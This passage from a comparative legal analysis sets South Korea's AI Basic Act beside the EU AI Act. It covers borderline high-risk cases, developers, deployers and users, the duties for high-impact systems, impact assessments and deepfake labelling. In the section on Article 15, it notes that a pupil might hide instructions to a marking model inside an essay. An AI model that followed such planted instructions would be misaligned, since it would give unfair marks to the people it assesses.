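The Korean procedure is more useful to a cautious company that wants an answer before launch, and the EU procedure to a customer, journalist or regulator who wants to check a company's decision later. Neither procedure requires the company to consult the people the system will be used to assess.

### Four borderline cases

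At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won, of the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, argued that it was still unclear which AI systems count as high-impact. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, the ZDNet Korea reporter 김 (2026) describes Kang's questions about insurance premiums, automated investment, personnel work other than hiring, and scores that an employee consults before deciding. Kang proposed defining the covered tasks more precisely so that companies could predict whether the rules apply, but did not argue that all of these uses should be high-impact. In the meantime, Kang said, some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" group for services that could harm consumers without being high-impact.

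The cases below assume that a vendor supplies the system, because AI that a company builds for its own use raises a separate question about whom the Korean law binds.

**Insurance pricing.** An AI system that sets an individual's life or health insurance premium is high-risk in the EU because Annex III lists that use. If the system evaluates the customer's health or habits, it is also engaged in profiling, so the exception cannot apply. Annex III does not list car or home insurance. The Korean statute could cover all of these types of insurance, since a premium is an obligation and a high one may make insurance unaffordable. But MSIT's guideline mentions loans and not insurance, so a Korean insurer would have some basis for concluding that its system is not high-impact. Asking MSIT for confirmation would be sensible, especially for health insurance.

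**Automated investment.** Kang pointed out that software which buys and sells shares by itself can also affect people greatly. A customer could lose a lifetime's savings. But Annex III is an exhaustive list with no entry for investment, so the software is not high-risk under it, however large the possible loss. The answer would change if the same service assessed customers' creditworthiness before lending them money to invest. In South Korea, the software would have to fit the entry on judgments that significantly affect rights or obligations. It fits poorly if it only trades under the customer's instructions, and somewhat better if it decides which customers may use the service. Full automation is not enough, because a system must also be in a listed field.

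**Allocation of tasks to employees.** Annex III covers the allocation of tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* lists work allocation among the draft's examples, along with tools that determine pay, assess performance or monitor behaviour. Software that gives a delivery company's best routes to the drivers with the highest past performance would be high-risk, and the exception would not apply because the software evaluates the drivers. A tool that assigned routes only by location and availability would probably fall outside the entry.

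It is unclear whether either tool is high-impact under Korean law. The statute lists hiring only as an example, so other personnel decisions could qualify if they significantly affect workers' rights or obligations. Route assignments that determine a driver's income might meet that standard. But MSIT's guideline names only fully automated hiring, so a company following it would most likely treat neither tool as high-impact.

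The two approaches differ most clearly on hiring scores that a person reviews. The European Commission gives the example of software that ranks candidates for recruiters who can override the ranking. The system is high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision and could exclude people, for instance because of their sex or a disability. Influencing who reaches the next stage is enough, even if the system does not determine the outcome.

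Under MSIT's guideline, the same system appears not to be high-impact because the hiring is not fully automated. Kang thinks that even when a person is involved, one has to check how much the AI's evaluation influenced the result. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job and the recruiter reads only the 50 applications that the software ranks highest. A person chooses whom to hire, but the software alone has rejected the other 1,950. The system is not high-impact if MSIT looks at the hiring process as a whole, but it probably is if MSIT looks at each stage, because the shortlisting is fully automated.

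The guideline's treatment of loans makes the exclusion harder to defend. A loan score may count as high-impact if it significantly affects the decision, even when a bank employee has the final say, yet the statute lists hiring and loan assessment together as examples of the same category. The Personal Information Protection Act may not help a rejected applicant either, because its right against automated decisions also does not apply when a person is meaningfully involved.

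## Who must obey each law, and whom does it protect?

The EU AI Act places duties for high-risk systems on companies throughout the supply chain, including those that use the systems, and aims to protect the people affected by the systems' output. South Korea's AI Basic Act, as MSIT interprets it, places duties for high-impact systems on the companies that make and sell AI, and mainly protects their customers. An employer that buys hiring software therefore has duties in the EU, while in South Korea the seller has duties towards the employer.

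### The regulated parties

The EU AI Act distinguishes four main parties: providers, deployers, importers and distributors. An importer is based in the EU and places on the EU market a system that carries the name of a company based outside the EU. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who passes the system on, such as a reseller. For high-risk systems, providers have the most duties and deployers have fewer. Distributors mainly check that the provider has met its obligations, for example by looking for the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements.

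A company's role can change under Article 25 of the EU Act. A reseller or deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. A company also becomes the provider if it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that wasn't high-risk, for instance by turning a general chatbot into a tool that ranks job applicants.

South Korea's statute regulates a single class, AI business operators, which can be companies, individuals or public bodies. It divides them into development business operators, which develop and provide AI, and use business operators, which use a developer's AI to provide products or services. But the articles on duties apply to AI business operators in general, so the statute does not settle which duties fall on which type. Park considers this a notable difference from the EU law, and MSIT had to divide the duties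 in its guidelines.

The decree and guidelines define the two sub-types in more detail, according to Andrew Eichen's IAPP article on the Act. Developing AI includes modifying someone else's system in a way that significantly affects its performance. A company that pays a contractor to build a system can also be its developer if it has enough control over the design. A company that develops a model and also offers services based on it can belong to both sub-types.

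Park and Eichen disagree about what happens when a company changes a system it has received. Park writes that neither the Korean statute nor the guidelines reassign roles after a substantial change, whereas the EU rule is clear. Eichen reports that a use business operator becomes a developer if it makes a fundamental change, and cites the guidance's example of building a general-purpose model into a high-impact system. Eichen is probably right about the guidelines because his account is more specific, but the guidelines do not bind courts.

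The legislative researcher Jung Joon-hwa still finds the division of responsibility inadequate. At the November 2026 seminar in Seoul that 김 covered, Jung gave the example of a model that works properly when a developer supplies it but becomes faulty through later training or updates.

### Why a company that uses AI counts as a user

Under the Korean Act, a user is a recipient of an AI product or service, most obviously a person typing into a chatbot. Under MSIT's guideline on high-impact AI, users also include companies that obtain AI for their own business, such as an employer with hiring software or a hospital with a diagnostic system. Shin & Kim confirm that the Act does not regulate users.

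According to MSIT, a "use business operator" delivers a product that performs an AI function for users, or offers an AI service for them to use. A company does not qualify if it uses AI internally to develop products or services for its own business, or if it sells what the AI has produced. Park reports that many people had expected the term to be the Korean version of "deployer", because the definition refers to providing products or services "by use of" someone else's AI. MSIT gave more weight to the word "provide".

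MSIT chose this reading because of concern that the wider one would burden every industry. The concern is better founded for generative AI than for high-impact AI. Companies of all sizes use chatbots to write letters and advertisements, and under the wider reading each would have had to work out whether the notice and labelling rules applied. The high-impact duties would have fallen on a smaller group, mainly employers, lenders, hospitals and public bodies that leave important decisions to AI. MSIT had already narrowed that group by limiting much of the high-impact category to full automation.

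The reading also leaves more of the work to companies that build and resell AI, some of which are American. CCIA (2025), a US lobby group for technology firms, asked MSIT to separate developers' duties from those of deployers that build AI into their services. It also wanted "user" to mean only the end user of a product or service, not a business that integrates AI into its own services. Developers have an interest in sharing duties with their customers, but Park, who is concerned with the people affected, also wants the law to distinguish developers from deployers.

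Eichen appears to read the guidelines more broadly than Park does. He says a business that provides services with an off-the-shelf AI system is an operator, and that only internal use for experiments, testing or reference is excluded. He also thinks the notice duty seems to apply when an operator uses a high-impact system to provide a service, even if the customer never deals with the AI directly. On that view, a hospital or bank might have duties. Park sets out the guidelines' exclusions in more detail, so his account is the safer guide to MSIT's position, but a company in doubt would do well to ask MSIT.

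### A hiring tool under both laws

Park explains the difference with an example. Developer A makes hiring software, startup B resells it unchanged, company C uses it to recruit, and D applies to C for a job. The comparison works only if the software rejects applicants without human review, because MSIT's guideline would not otherwise treat it as high-impact.

| Party | EU AI Act | AI Basic Act, as MSIT interprets it |
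| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer A | Provider, with the most duties | Development and use business operator, with duties |
| Reseller B | Distributor, with light duties | Use business operator, with many of the same duties as A |
| Hiring company C | Deployer, with duties | User, protected |
| Applicant D | Affected person, protected | Affected person, with little direct protection |

In the EU, both A and C have duties that protect D. A must design the software so that people can oversee it. C must assign someone to oversee it and tell D that C is using the system. D can also ask C to explain what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, on ai-act-law.eu, limits this right to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that D considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.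 D can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the Act does not entitle D to compensation. Most of these protections start only in December 2027, when the duties for Annex III systems begin to apply.

South Korea's duties are already in force, but most of them benefit C, the user of the product. The operators, A and B, must tell C that the product uses AI, plan how to explain its results, and protect C as a user. The guideline on operators' duties also calls for efforts to compensate users after an incident. The Act does not require C to tell D, the applicant, that software will judge the application, or to explain a rejection.

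The Act gives D only weak direct protection. Article 35 requires operators to try to assess a high-impact system's effect on fundamental rights before they provide it, but MSIT cannot order a correction or impose a fine if they don't. The task also falls on A and B, which may never deal with an applicant and would have to predict how C will use the software. Article 3 states a general principle that affected people should be able to get a meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind an AI result, as far as is technically and reasonably possible, but it does not make a particular company responsible for providing one.

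Park calls the impact assessment the only rule in the Act that protects affected persons. ITIF also lists Article 34, which contains the main duties for high-impact AI. Article 34 supports Park on the protection plan, because that plan is for users. Its other items, such as risk management and human oversight, do not specify whom they protect. Eichen reports that the guidelines require both types of operator to identify the groups a system affects and analyse the risks to each. D would therefore benefit if A tested its software for bias against older applicants, but could not demand that A do so.

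The Personal Information Protection Act gives D a stronger right, to refuse or question the decision, but only if the decision is fully automated. High-impact status in hiring also depends on full automation, so if a recruiter at C meaningfully reviews the software's ranking, D loses the right and the software probably stops being high-impact.

### Park's objection and MSIT's partial answer

Park mainly objects that the Korean law protects the wrong people. He writes that AI "does not read contracts to decide whom to affect". Environmental law protects everyone a dangerous product might harm, including people who never bought it, and he thinks AI law should do the same. The approach of protecting users comes from telecommunications, which MSIT has long regulated. A network operator can have great power over its business customers, but AI developers generally have no comparable power over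 hospitals, railway companies or nuclear plant operators, which can protect themselves by contract.

He also objects to the work MSIT assigns to developers and resellers. Under the guideline, they should monitor systems in operation, collect feedback and arrange human supervision, but they often have no access to a system once a customer is running it. In the hiring example, B may be a startup with less money and bargaining power than C. EU law makes C responsible for oversight during use and requires A to build software that makes oversight possible.

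This objection is convincing when the user is a large organisation, but less so when the user is a consumer. Park accepts that consumers deserve more protection than business users, though he would look first to consumer law for that protection.

The guideline on operators' duties partly answers the objection. It distinguishes between users whom the AI affects directly and users whom it does not, such as C. In C's case, it recommends that the seller design its user protection plan with affected persons in mind. It also calls for efforts to assess how well a system protects those people's rights, and recommends considering their opinions every three or six months. A would therefore need to hear from rejected applicants, whom it could probably reach only through C. Park notes that these measures have no basis in the statute, so a company that ignored them would not clearly be breaking the law.

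A court could also reject MSIT's interpretation. Park argues that the name "use business operator", the phrase "by use of" and the Act's European model all point to deployers. MSIT can argue in response that the definition requires the operator to provide an AI product or service, and C provides neither to D. If a court agreed with Park, C would become an operator, but it would still owe the duty to give notice to users, and D is not a user under either interpretation because D does not receive an AI product or service. D would benefit much more if the Assembly replaced "user" with "affected person", a change that the presidential council on AI strategy has told MSIT to prepare.

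According to Park, a separate law on AI in public administration will require public bodies that deploy AI to assess its impact from 28 February 2027, a duty that private employers lack.

### A bank that builds its own loan-screening AI

When an employer uses a vendor's hiring software, at least the vendor has duties under the Korean law. A bank that builds its own loan-screening system has no vendor. In 김's report, the lawyer Kang Ji-won uses this case to show how the word "provide" could leave a gap. The bank provides loans to its customers but uses the AI only internally. It could argue that it is neither a development business operator, because it does not provide the AI it develops, nor a use business operator, because it offers no AI product or service.

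If that argument succeeded, the bank might not have to tell applicants that AI had assessed them. Kang pointed out that people need to know this before they can challenge the result or seek redress. Kang did not claim that the bank is exempt, and called that interpretation out of step with reality. The proposal was to clarify the definitions so that companies could not rely on it.

MSIT's exclusion of companies that use AI internally is a good argument for the bank. There is also a good argument against it, because the statute lists loan assessment as a high-impact use and lenders are the obvious companies to carry it out. In an example from Shin & Kim, a company that develops its own generative AI and provides a loan-screening service with it is both a development and a use business operator, with duties for high-impact AI. The example would cover Kang's bank only if lending to customers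 counts as providing a loan-screening service.

Even if the bank is an operator, it may not have to notify applicants. Shin & Kim note that the Enforcement Decree waives some or all of the notice and labelling duties for AI that an operator uses only for internal work. The bank could argue that screening applications is internal work, and an applicant could reply that a decision about a customer is not.

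If the bank is right, applicants could have less protection when a bank builds a system than when it buys an identical one, because a vendor would have to manage the risks and keep records. The largest banks are probably most able to build their own.

Korean credit law fills some of the gap. Since 2020 the Credit Information Act has let people ask a lender whether it evaluated them automatically and what main criteria it used. But that right covers only evaluations in which no employee takes part.

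The EU AI Act clearly covers the bank. In Digital Policy Alert's copy of the Act's definitions, a provider includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, even if only for their own use. The bank is therefore both provider and deployer. Annex III lists credit scoring of individuals, so the bank will have both sets of duties from December 2027. A rejected applicant will be able to ask for an explanation even if a loan officer made the final decision, as long as the officer based it on the system's output.

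### Companies abroad and their representatives

Both laws apply to some companies outside their territory. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* says the Korean AI Basic Act covers activities abroad that affect the domestic market or users in South Korea. Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers anywhere that place a system or general-purpose model on the EU market or put a system into service there, and deployers located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if people in the EU use their system's output. A recruitment agency in Seoul that ranks applicants for a French employer could therefore have duties under EU law, even if its software never runs in Europe.

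The Korean test may be broader in one respect, because a foreign service can affect Korean users even if no one markets it in South Korea. But its reach also depends on who counts as an operator. Suppose a company in California buys hiring software there and uses it to screen people in Seoul for U.S. jobs. On MSIT's interpretation, the company is a user and the applicants are only affected persons, so MSIT would have little basis for imposing duties on the company.

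Some foreign operators must also appoint a local representative. This duty applies to an operator that has no address or place of business in South Korea and meets any one of the four conditions in Article 29 of the Enforcement Decree:

- total turnover of at least KRW 1 trillion (about USD 670 million) in the previous year
- turnover from AI services of at least KRW 10 billion (about USD 6.7 million) in the previous year
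- an average of at least 1 million users a day in South Korea during the last three months of the previous year
- a previous administrative fine under the Act

Park and Shin & Kim report the same figures but describe the last condition differently. Park counts any past fine under the Act, while Shin & Kim count only fines for disobeying a corrective order. The difference matters little in practice during the grace period, when MSIT generally does not impose fines.

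The operator must appoint the representative in writing and report the appointment to MSIT. The representative submits the safety results that operators of the largest systems must give MSIT, requests confirmation of whether a system is high-impact, and supports the measures required for high-impact systems.

A large foreign manufacturer that provides one minor AI product in South Korea could need a representative because of its total turnover, while a small foreign company with a high-impact system might not. ITIF wants the Assembly to remove the revenue and user thresholds, base stricter oversight on whether a system is high-impact, and treat domestic and foreign companies alike.

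The EU already ties its requirement to the type of AI. Under Article 22, a non-EU provider of any size must appoint an authorised representative before making a high-risk system available in the EU. This duty will take effect with the other high-risk duties. Article 54 has required the same of non-EU providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, except for open-source models that do not pose systemic risk. The representative keeps documents for the authorities and must resign if it has reason to believe the provider is breaking the law. Foreign deployers do not need a representative.

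### Defence, research, personal use and open source

Both laws exclude military AI. The EU exclusion covers systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. If the police later use the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the EU AI Act applies. Article 4 of the AI Basic Act excludes AI developed and used only for national defence or security, but leaves a presidential decree to specify which AI qualifies, so the Korean government has more control over how wide the exclusion is.

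The EU AI Act excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research and testing before a product's release, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Korean Act has no general research exclusion, but one is less necessary because a laboratory that develops AI without providing it to anyone is not a development business operator. As Eichen notes, the guidelines also exclude internal use for experiments and testing.

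People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers under the EU AI Act. South Korea's law leaves users unregulated even when they act professionally. A parent who makes a fake video for a birthday party has no duties under either law. An advertising agency that publishes a deepfake must disclose in the EU that the content is artificial, but in South Korea MSIT would probably treat the agency as a user, with no duty to disclose. Park considers the lack of duties for users a serious omission because end users make most deepfakes.

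The EU exemption for open-source AI systems is narrow, since it does not apply to systems that are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties. Open-source general-purpose models benefit more. If such a model does not pose systemic risk, its provider does not have to prepare technical documentation or information for companies that build on the model, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

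The AI Basic Act has no general exemption for open-source releases. Under MSIT's guidelines, developers of high-impact AI should provide information and training to use business operators. Park points out that this is hard for models anyone can download from a site such as Hugging Face, because the developer may not know who has downloaded them. He also finds it unclear whether general-purpose models are outside the high-impact rules, so a developer cannot be sure whether its duties depend on what others build with its model. Under the guidance Eichen describes, a company that builds such a model into a high-impact system becomes a developer itself, but this does not clearly release the original developer from its duties.

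## What must be done for a high-impact or high-risk system?

Software that marks secondary school exams is high-impact in Korea and high-risk in the EU, even if a teacher confirms every mark. Annex III of the EU AI Act includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes. The Korean list, in CSET's translation, includes "student assessment" up to secondary education. MSIT's guideline counts hiring software only if it is fully automated, but sets no such limit for exams. Article 34 of the AI Basic Act already imposes five duties on a company that sells exam-marking software. In the EU, the company will have more than a dozen duties from December 2027, and the schools will have duties too.

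### South Korea's five duties

Under Article 34, an operator that provides high-impact AI must:

- draw up and run a risk management plan
- draw up and carry out a plan for explaining the AI's results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data, as far as this is technically possible
- draw up and run a plan to protect users
- have people manage and supervise the AI
- write and keep documents that show what it has done

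The national AI committee can add further measures, as Future of Privacy Forum notes.

The Enforcement Decree requires operators to publish the main points of their three plans, and the name and contact details of the person who supervises the AI, on their website or at their premises. They may leave out trade secrets. They must also keep evidence of their measures for five years.

Most of the detail is in a guideline on operators' duties from the Ministry of Science and ICT and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards body. To manage risk, an operator should identify what could go wrong, rate how severe and how frequent the harm would be, and then remove, reduce, monitor or accept each risk. For example, a company might find that its exam-marking tool gives too few marks to correct but unusual answers. It could retrain the model or send such answers to a teacher. The people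 responsible for risk should work separately from the developers, although a small company can give the task to an employee who has other duties.

How detailed an explanation is can depend on what is at stake. If a result substantially affects a user's rights, the operator should explain that particular result, while a general description of the system is enough for results with minor effects. When a user objects, an expert can look at the case again or use the system's logs to give reasons. Someone should have clear authority to step in at once if the system behaves abnormally, though human supervision does not have to be round the clock.

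### Which parts are binding?

The statute and the decree bind operators, but the guideline does not. Article 34(2) lets MSIT set out more detailed measures in a ministerial notice, but MSIT may only recommend that operators follow them. The notice's wording can mislead because its articles list things operators "must" do, such as having a risk policy and a risk team.

A company with no risk management plan is therefore breaking the law, and MSIT can order it to correct this. A company whose plan skips some of the steps the guideline recommends may still be complying, and to act against it, MSIT would have to show that the plan fell short of a duty the statute states in one line. Most companies will probably follow the guideline anyway, because it is the most detailed account of what MSIT expects.

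Park finds the guideline too general because it doesn't adapt its procedures to different uses. He thinks a company should explain a decision about a person by setting out the criteria. For a system that affects physical safety, he thinks safety standards, test methods and incident logs are more useful.

### Who does what under the guideline?

Park's table of the guideline lists 23 items, 17 of which apply to both development business operators and use business operators. This summary leaves out one disputed item.

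| Duty | Both types of operator | Development business operators only | Use business operators only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management | Finding, rating and treating risks; responsible staff; information for others | None | None |
| Explanation | None | Documenting how the AI works; describing the training data | Preparing and giving explanations |
| User protection | Data management, testing, monitoring, feedback | Design of the algorithm and system | None |
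| Human oversight | Rules for when and how people intervene, inspections, training | None | None |
| Records | Writing and keeping documents | None | None |

The missing item is the guarantee of user rights, which includes efforts to compensate users after an incident. Park assigns this duty only to developers in his table, but describes it in his text as a duty of use business operators.

The two types of operator handle even the shared items differently. A developer should look for risks in the design, data and training, while a use business operator should use complaints, accident reports and repair records to find risks that appear in practice.

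A reseller that changes nothing has less to do than the table shows, because Article 27(3) of the Enforcement Decree treats it as having met the first three duties to the extent that its supplier has met them. This partly answers Park's complaint that the guideline overburdens small resellers. But the reseller must still meet the human oversight and record-keeping duties itself, and oversight is probably the hardest duty for a company that only resells a product. It can ask the developer for the documents it needs, and the developer must make an effort to cooperate.

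Many exam-marking tools will run on a general-purpose language model from another company. Under the guideline, the company that builds the tool is its developer, so it has to describe training data it may never have seen. If the model is open source, MSIT advises the company to record the model's name and version, note what kinds of sources the data came from, and concentrate on testing the model's output.

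### What the EU requires before a sale

Before it sells the exam-marking tool, the provider must meet all the technical requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks from both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse for as long as the system is in use. The provider must also consider whether the system could harm people under 18, who will make up most of the exam candidates. Article 10 requires the training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A company that trained its tool on essays from a few selective schools would have to check how it marks essays from other schools.

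Article 11 requires technical documentation detailed enough for an authority to judge whether the system complies. Smaller companies can use a simplified form, and the Digital Omnibus on AI extended this option to somewhat larger ones, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under Article 12, the system must be able to log events automatically so that someone can later trace how it reached a mark. Article 13 requires instructions that tell the school how accurate the tool is, where it tends to fail and how to interpret its output.

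Article 14 requires systems to be designed for human oversight. A teacher must be able to understand the tool's limits, reject a mark and stop the tool, and must be made aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 15 requires suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For instance, a pupil should not be able to get a better mark by hiding instructions to the model in an essay.

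The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling and incidents. The provider then carries out a conformity assessment to check that the AI system meets the requirements. For most Annex III systems, including those in education, the provider does the assessment itself. An outside body takes part for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside assessment. The provider of the exam-marking tool then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in the EU database.

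So no independent expert has to examine the tool before schools start using it. MSIT's guideline goes further by recommending that operators above a certain size have an independent internal unit or an outside body check their work. But operators don't have to follow that recommendation, whereas an EU provider that signs a false declaration breaks a binding rule.

The next table shows which of the EU duties on the company have a Korean equivalent.

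| EU duty on the provider | Binding in South Korea | Recommended in South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management | A plan, with its main points published | Steps for finding, rating and treating risks |
| Data quality | An outline of the training data in the explanation plan | Data management and quality checks |
| Technical documents, kept for ten years | Evidence of the measures, kept for five years | A standard form |
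| Automatic logs | No express duty | Use of logs to answer objections |
| Design for human oversight | People to manage and supervise the AI | Methods for stopping or correcting it |
| Accuracy and security | No express duty | Testing and evaluation |
| Conformity assessment and CE mark | Only a review of whether the AI is high-impact | Independent checks for larger operators |
| Registration in a public database | Publication by the operator itself | None |
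| Reports of serious incidents to an authority | None in Article 34 | Monitoring and response |

### When the marking goes wrong

Suppose a teacher notices after a term that the tool gives low marks to correct answers from pupils still learning the language of instruction.

An EU school is a deployer under Article 26. It must follow the system's instructions for use, assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell pupils about the system. If it has reason to think that the system puts pupils' rights at risk, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority.

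The provider must separately monitor how the tool performs after sale. If the tool does not comply with the Act, the provider must investigate and then correct, disable or withdraw it. The problem could also be a "serious incident", which includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as those against discrimination. The provider must normally report a serious incident to the authority within 15 days of learning of it. A pupil whose mark led to a significant decision, such as having to repeat a year, could ask the school to explain the tool's part in that decision.

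In South Korea the school is a user and has none of these duties. The company should have a way to collect feedback, and under the guideline it should respond to the problem and revise its risk management plan. But it may not hear about the problem, because the school does not have to report it. Even if the company hears about it, Article 34 does not require it to tell MSIT or the other schools that use the tool. The school can ask for an explanation of the marks, but the pupils rely on the school to pass it on.

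### Can developers do the deployment work?

Park objects that developers often cannot perform the deployment tasks MSIT has given them. These include monitoring, collecting feedback, detecting errors, providing a way to shut the system down, inspecting it regularly and training people to use it.

He would divide human oversight by type of system. Where AI affects people's rights, as in hiring, he thinks the deployer should have a person take part in each decision. Where AI affects physical safety, he thinks a person should supervise the system and step in when necessary. He would give that task to developers so that they can act in an emergency.

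Park is right about oversight, but his argument is weaker on monitoring. If the exam-marking tool runs on the company's own servers, the company can count how often teachers change a mark and notice any increase. The EU also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, so this duty is not unique to MSIT's rules. But the company cannot see that the changed marks belong mostly to pupils learning the language, and it cannot make a busy teacher read the essays before confirming the marks. If the school runs a copy on its own computers, the company may not see anything.

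The larger gap in the Korean rules is that a reseller can request documents from the developer, but neither can require a school to report what happens in the classroom. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to pass relevant information back to the provider. MSIT could recommend the same in its guideline, but could not easily impose it on schools while it treats them as users.

### Impact assessments

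An impact assessment identifies in advance whose rights a system could harm and how. Article 35 of the AI Basic Act provides only that operators "shall endeavor" to carry one out. Any assessment must consider groups especially vulnerable to AI. MSIT cannot force operators to carry out an assessment, so the main incentive is commercial. Public bodies seeking to use high-impact AI must give priority consideration to products that have undergone one. Future of Privacy Forum calls this use of public purchasing relatively novel.

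The incentive could work well for the maker of an exam-marking tool, since many of its customers are public schools. It would have little effect on a company that sells hiring software to private employers. It also only gives assessed tools priority in consideration, so a school could still choose a cheaper tool that hasn't been assessed.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A public school must therefore assess the exam-marking tool before first using it, while a private company that uses hiring software generally does not have to do an assessment. The school must describe how and how often it will use the tool, which groups of people the tool could affect and how it could harm them, who will oversee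 it, and what the school will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

A school knows things the company does not, such as how many of its pupils have dyslexia and whether a mark decides who moves up a year. Korean operators usually lack such knowledge, so Park expects them to conduct "imaginary assessments". He would give the task to deployers, starting with public bodies. The Korean law on AI in public administration will give public bodies this task from February 2027.

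The difference may be smaller in practice. In similar cases, an EU school can rely on an assessment the provider has already done, so companies that sell to many schools will probably prepare one that each school can adapt. MSIT also suggests that operators use the impact assessment as part of their compulsory risk management plan, which may encourage some to do one. It says it will revise its impact assessment guideline to work with the EU template once the EU publishes it. Park asks why South Korea put its rules into effect before they were finished, if it meant to wait for the EU's template.

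### Avoiding duplication with sector rules

Under Article 34(3) of the AI Basic Act, an operator that takes equivalent measures under another law counts as having met its Article 34 duties. On this basis, the Enforcement Decree exempts digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from Article 34 only. The maker of a digital medical product would still have to review whether the product is high-impact, tell users that it uses AI, and try to assess its effect on fundamental rights.

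The exam-marking company does not get this relief, because education is not on the decree's list. Complying with data protection law will help it only partly. According to the guideline, the two sets of rules have similar safeguards, but those in data protection law deal only with privacy risks and would not cover unfair marking.

The EU has two arrangements, depending on the product. Products in Section A of the EU AI Act's Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, must meet both the Act and the product law, though a manufacturer can combine the tests and paperwork. Recital 5 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that the Commission can now reduce the overlap by limiting particular AI duties where the product law already gives an equivalent level of protection. Until the Commission does so, the maker of an AI diagnostic device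 will have to meet both laws in full from August 2028, when the AI duties for products begin. In South Korea, complying with the law on digital medical products can already count as compliance with Article 34 of the AI Basic Act.

For products in Section B, such as aircraft, the sector's own law contains the AI requirements. Rules made under some powers in aviation law already had to take the EU AI Act's technical requirements into account, and the 2026 amendment extended this duty to more of those powers. The amendment also moved machinery into Section B because applying both machinery law and the EU AI Act might have caused overlaps, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The Commission must add the substance of Articles 9 to 15 to machinery law, along with the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Until then, manufacturers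 can use harmonised standards written for the EU AI Act to show that they comply.

The list of rules to be carried over does not include Article 26, which requires deployers to oversee and monitor high-risk AI systems. A manufacturer of factory robots will therefore have much the same AI duties as before, but a factory that uses the robots will not have a deployer's duties under the EU AI Act. Any such duties will have to come from workplace safety law.

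## What must people be told about AI and its output?

Both laws require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and to mark what the AI produces so that others can find out where it came from. These rules have applied in South Korea since 22 January 2026 and in the EU since 2 August 2026, while the EU's duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. The disclosure rules affect many more companies than the high-risk and high-impact rules do, because they cover ordinary chatbots and image generators.

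### South Korea's three duties

Article 31 of the AI Basic Act requires AI business operators to:

- tell users in advance that a product or service uses high-impact or generative AI
- indicate that generative AI produced an output
- tell users clearly when an AI system produced sound, images or video that are hard to distinguish from real ones

MSIT calls realistic AI-generated material "deepfakes". A lifelike video from a generative model falls under both the general duty to mark output and the stricter duty on deepfakes. Park attributes this overlap to a drafting error.

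Advance notice is easy to give because the Enforcement Decree lets an operator put it on the packaging, in a manual, in the contract or terms of use, on the screen, or on a sign where it provides the service. Park questions whether such a general disclosure satisfies the statute, which requires the operator to notify users before they start. Terms of use are the weakest method, since few people read them. Eichen says operators need not give notice or add labels where it is already obvious that a product or its content is AI. DLA Piper explains that MSIT can fine an operator directly for failing to give advance notice, but first orders the operator to correct a missing label.

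### Marks inside a service and on exported files

MSIT published a guideline on these duties on 22 January 2026 and a revised version five days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*. Companies had told the ministry that the statute and decree alone were hard to apply, so the guideline goes through common types of service. It is more lenient about output that stays inside a service than about output that people can download or share.

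Inside the service, a logo or a short text is enough. A chatbot can show a notice at the start of a conversation or keep a logo in the chat window. The maker of a voice-controlled appliance can print the notice on the casing. A game company can identify an AI character in the character's name and tell players at login that AI generates the voices. A writing tool needs a logo and a notice before use, but no label on each text it drafts.

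When output leaves the service, the operator must mark the output itself. Shin & Kim list the methods the guideline accepts for each format. The machine-readable methods are digital watermarks (patterns hidden in the pixels or sound for software to detect) and metadata (information stored in the file alongside the content).

| Output | Mark that people can perceive | Machine-readable mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
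| Text document | Statement at the head of the document | Metadata |
| Image | Logo in the image | Watermark or metadata |
| Video | Logo on part of the screen, or a notice at the start | Watermark or metadata |
| Deepfake video | Logo or similar mark throughout playback | Not sufficient |
| Audio | Short notice at the start | Watermark or metadata |

Under Article 23(2) of South Korea's Enforcement Decree, an operator that relies on a machine-readable mark must also give at least one notice in text or speech. The passage of the 2025 draft decree that CCIA summarised did not include this condition and let operators choose between human-readable and machine-readable labels. Park reports that the chair of the National Assembly's Science and ICT Committee told MSIT to add the condition.

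Shin & Kim explain that the operator must give the added notice when the user downloads the file, so a message on the screen is enough. The message is not part of the file. If someone downloads an AI-generated cartoon and sends it to a friend, the friend may see nothing to show that AI made it, although software could still read the hidden mark.

For deepfakes, the operator must use a mark that people can see or hear. The decree also requires operators to consider their main users' age, physical abilities and social circumstances, so a small logo might not be enough in a service for people with poor sight. Article 31(3) relaxes the rule for artistic and creative works by letting the operator show the notice before or after the work, or convey it by non-visible means, so that it does not spoil the viewing. Even without this exception, webtoons and animation can carry invisible watermarks,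 as KoreaTechDesk notes, because nobody would mistake them for real footage.

### What Article 50 requires in the EU

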